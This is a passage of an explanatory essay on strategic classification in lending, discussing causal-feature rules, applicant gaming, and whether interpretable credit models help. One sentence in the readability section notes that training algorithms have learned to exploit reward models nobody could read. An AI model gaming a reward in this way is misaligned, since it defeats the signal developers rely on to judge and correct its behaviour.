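The burden can be worthwhile if the effort makes people better borrowers. Suppose applicants with family support can repay a loan if they earn at least $40,000, while those without support need $60,000. The lender can't see who has support, so it approves anyone who earns $60,000. At first this wrongly rejects supported applicants who earn between $40,000 and $60,000. But if applicants can and will raise their income by up to $20,000 to get a loan, everyone in that range reaches the cut-off. Anyone still below it started below $40,000 and couldn't have repaid, so the lender no longer makes mistakes.

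*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. The result requires that hidden factors make the outcome uncertain only within a limited range of the causal features, and that people are willing to make the effort needed to leave that range. A suitable rule that uses only causes of the outcome then makes no errors after people respond, and still makes none if they later become willing to make more effort. But if applicants in the example could raise their income by only $10,000, the lender would still wrongly reject supported applicants who earned between $40,000 and $50,000.

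If a rule rewards non-causal features as well as causal ones, people may change the non-causal ones instead. Góis and colleagues give the example of education, which might predict repayment only because both depend on family background. An applicant who finds it easier to take a course than to earn more would take the course and still default.

When hidden factors matter at every income level, no rule can be perfect. Góis and colleagues show that if a model predicts probabilities from causes alone, its expected loss still has an upper limit, even if the developer trained it before anyone responded. A similar model that uses every feature has no such limit. The causal model does without the information the other features would have given about the hidden factors. If the only hidden factor is a yes-or-no fact such as family support, that information amounts to at most one bit per case.

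In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best rule gave less weight to the non-causal feature as people became willing to make more effort, and eventually ignored it. When people made more effort than the developer had expected, rules that used the non-causal feature made mistakes, while causal rules that had reached zero error stayed at zero. These tests used entirely or partly artificial data. Góis and colleagues acknowledge that their main result depends on the limited range of uncertainty and on people being able to make the necessary effort. Few people can raise their income by $20,000 to get a loan, so the second condition may often fail. Using only causal features also lowers accuracy when nobody is gaming, as Nastl and Hardt found in 16 prediction tasks.

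Applicants don't always benefit from such a rule. Góis and colleagues find that if people care only about approval and the effort it takes, they are worse off when a lender starts to anticipate their responses. They can be better off if default would also hurt them, for instance because they would lose their home, since a stricter rule may lead them to improve instead of taking on a loan they can't repay. In one example, this is true even when default hurts an applicant less than approval helps them.

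### Does a readable model help?

Lipton left open whether an interpretable model would stay accurate in new settings. But a readable model lets its owner look for relationships that won't last, which is how researchers found the misleading asthma rule. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) attributes a growing number of failures of complex models to poor validation and understanding. It notes that a logistic regression score is the sum of its variables' effects, so a lender can check the effects one by one and use them to explain a rejection. This evidence comes from individual cases, though, and doesn't show how often reading a model prevents a failure.

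Reading a weight also doesn't show how easily people can change the feature, or whether changing it would affect the outcome. The survey guesses about Kenyan phone users suggest that people are poor at judging how easily a feature can be changed. Lipton points out that weights can mislead about effects on the outcome. A model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes age and immune problems.

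Explanations added to a complex model after it is built are a weaker safeguard. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that such an explanation is separate from the model that makes the prediction. It also cites research on credit scoring in which these explanations became less stable as one outcome became rarer. Defaults are usually much rarer than repayments, so a lender's explanations might be unreliable.

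The Kenya experiment gives the best evidence that knowing a rule helps the people being scored to game it. But all its rules were short enough to read, so it measured the effect of disclosing a rule, not of making one readable. A lender can keep a readable model secret and still benefit from being able to read it, without the added gaming. Unreadable models can also be gamed, since training algorithms have learned to exploit reward models that nobody could read. Readability probably matters most when a lender has to explain its decisions, because an accurate explanation of a simple rule also shows applicants what to change.

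*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) argues that gaming needn't be a problem. If a lender builds a credit score properly, anything that raises the score should also lower the risk of default, so nobody could have a good score and be a bad borrower. This standard is useful but hard to meet. The credit scores that Lipton describes come from a readable model, yet borrowers can raise them by asking for a higher credit limit. Reading the model makes that weakness easy to find. The lender could then score the amount owed instead of the share of the credit limit used, if the amount owed predicted default well enough.
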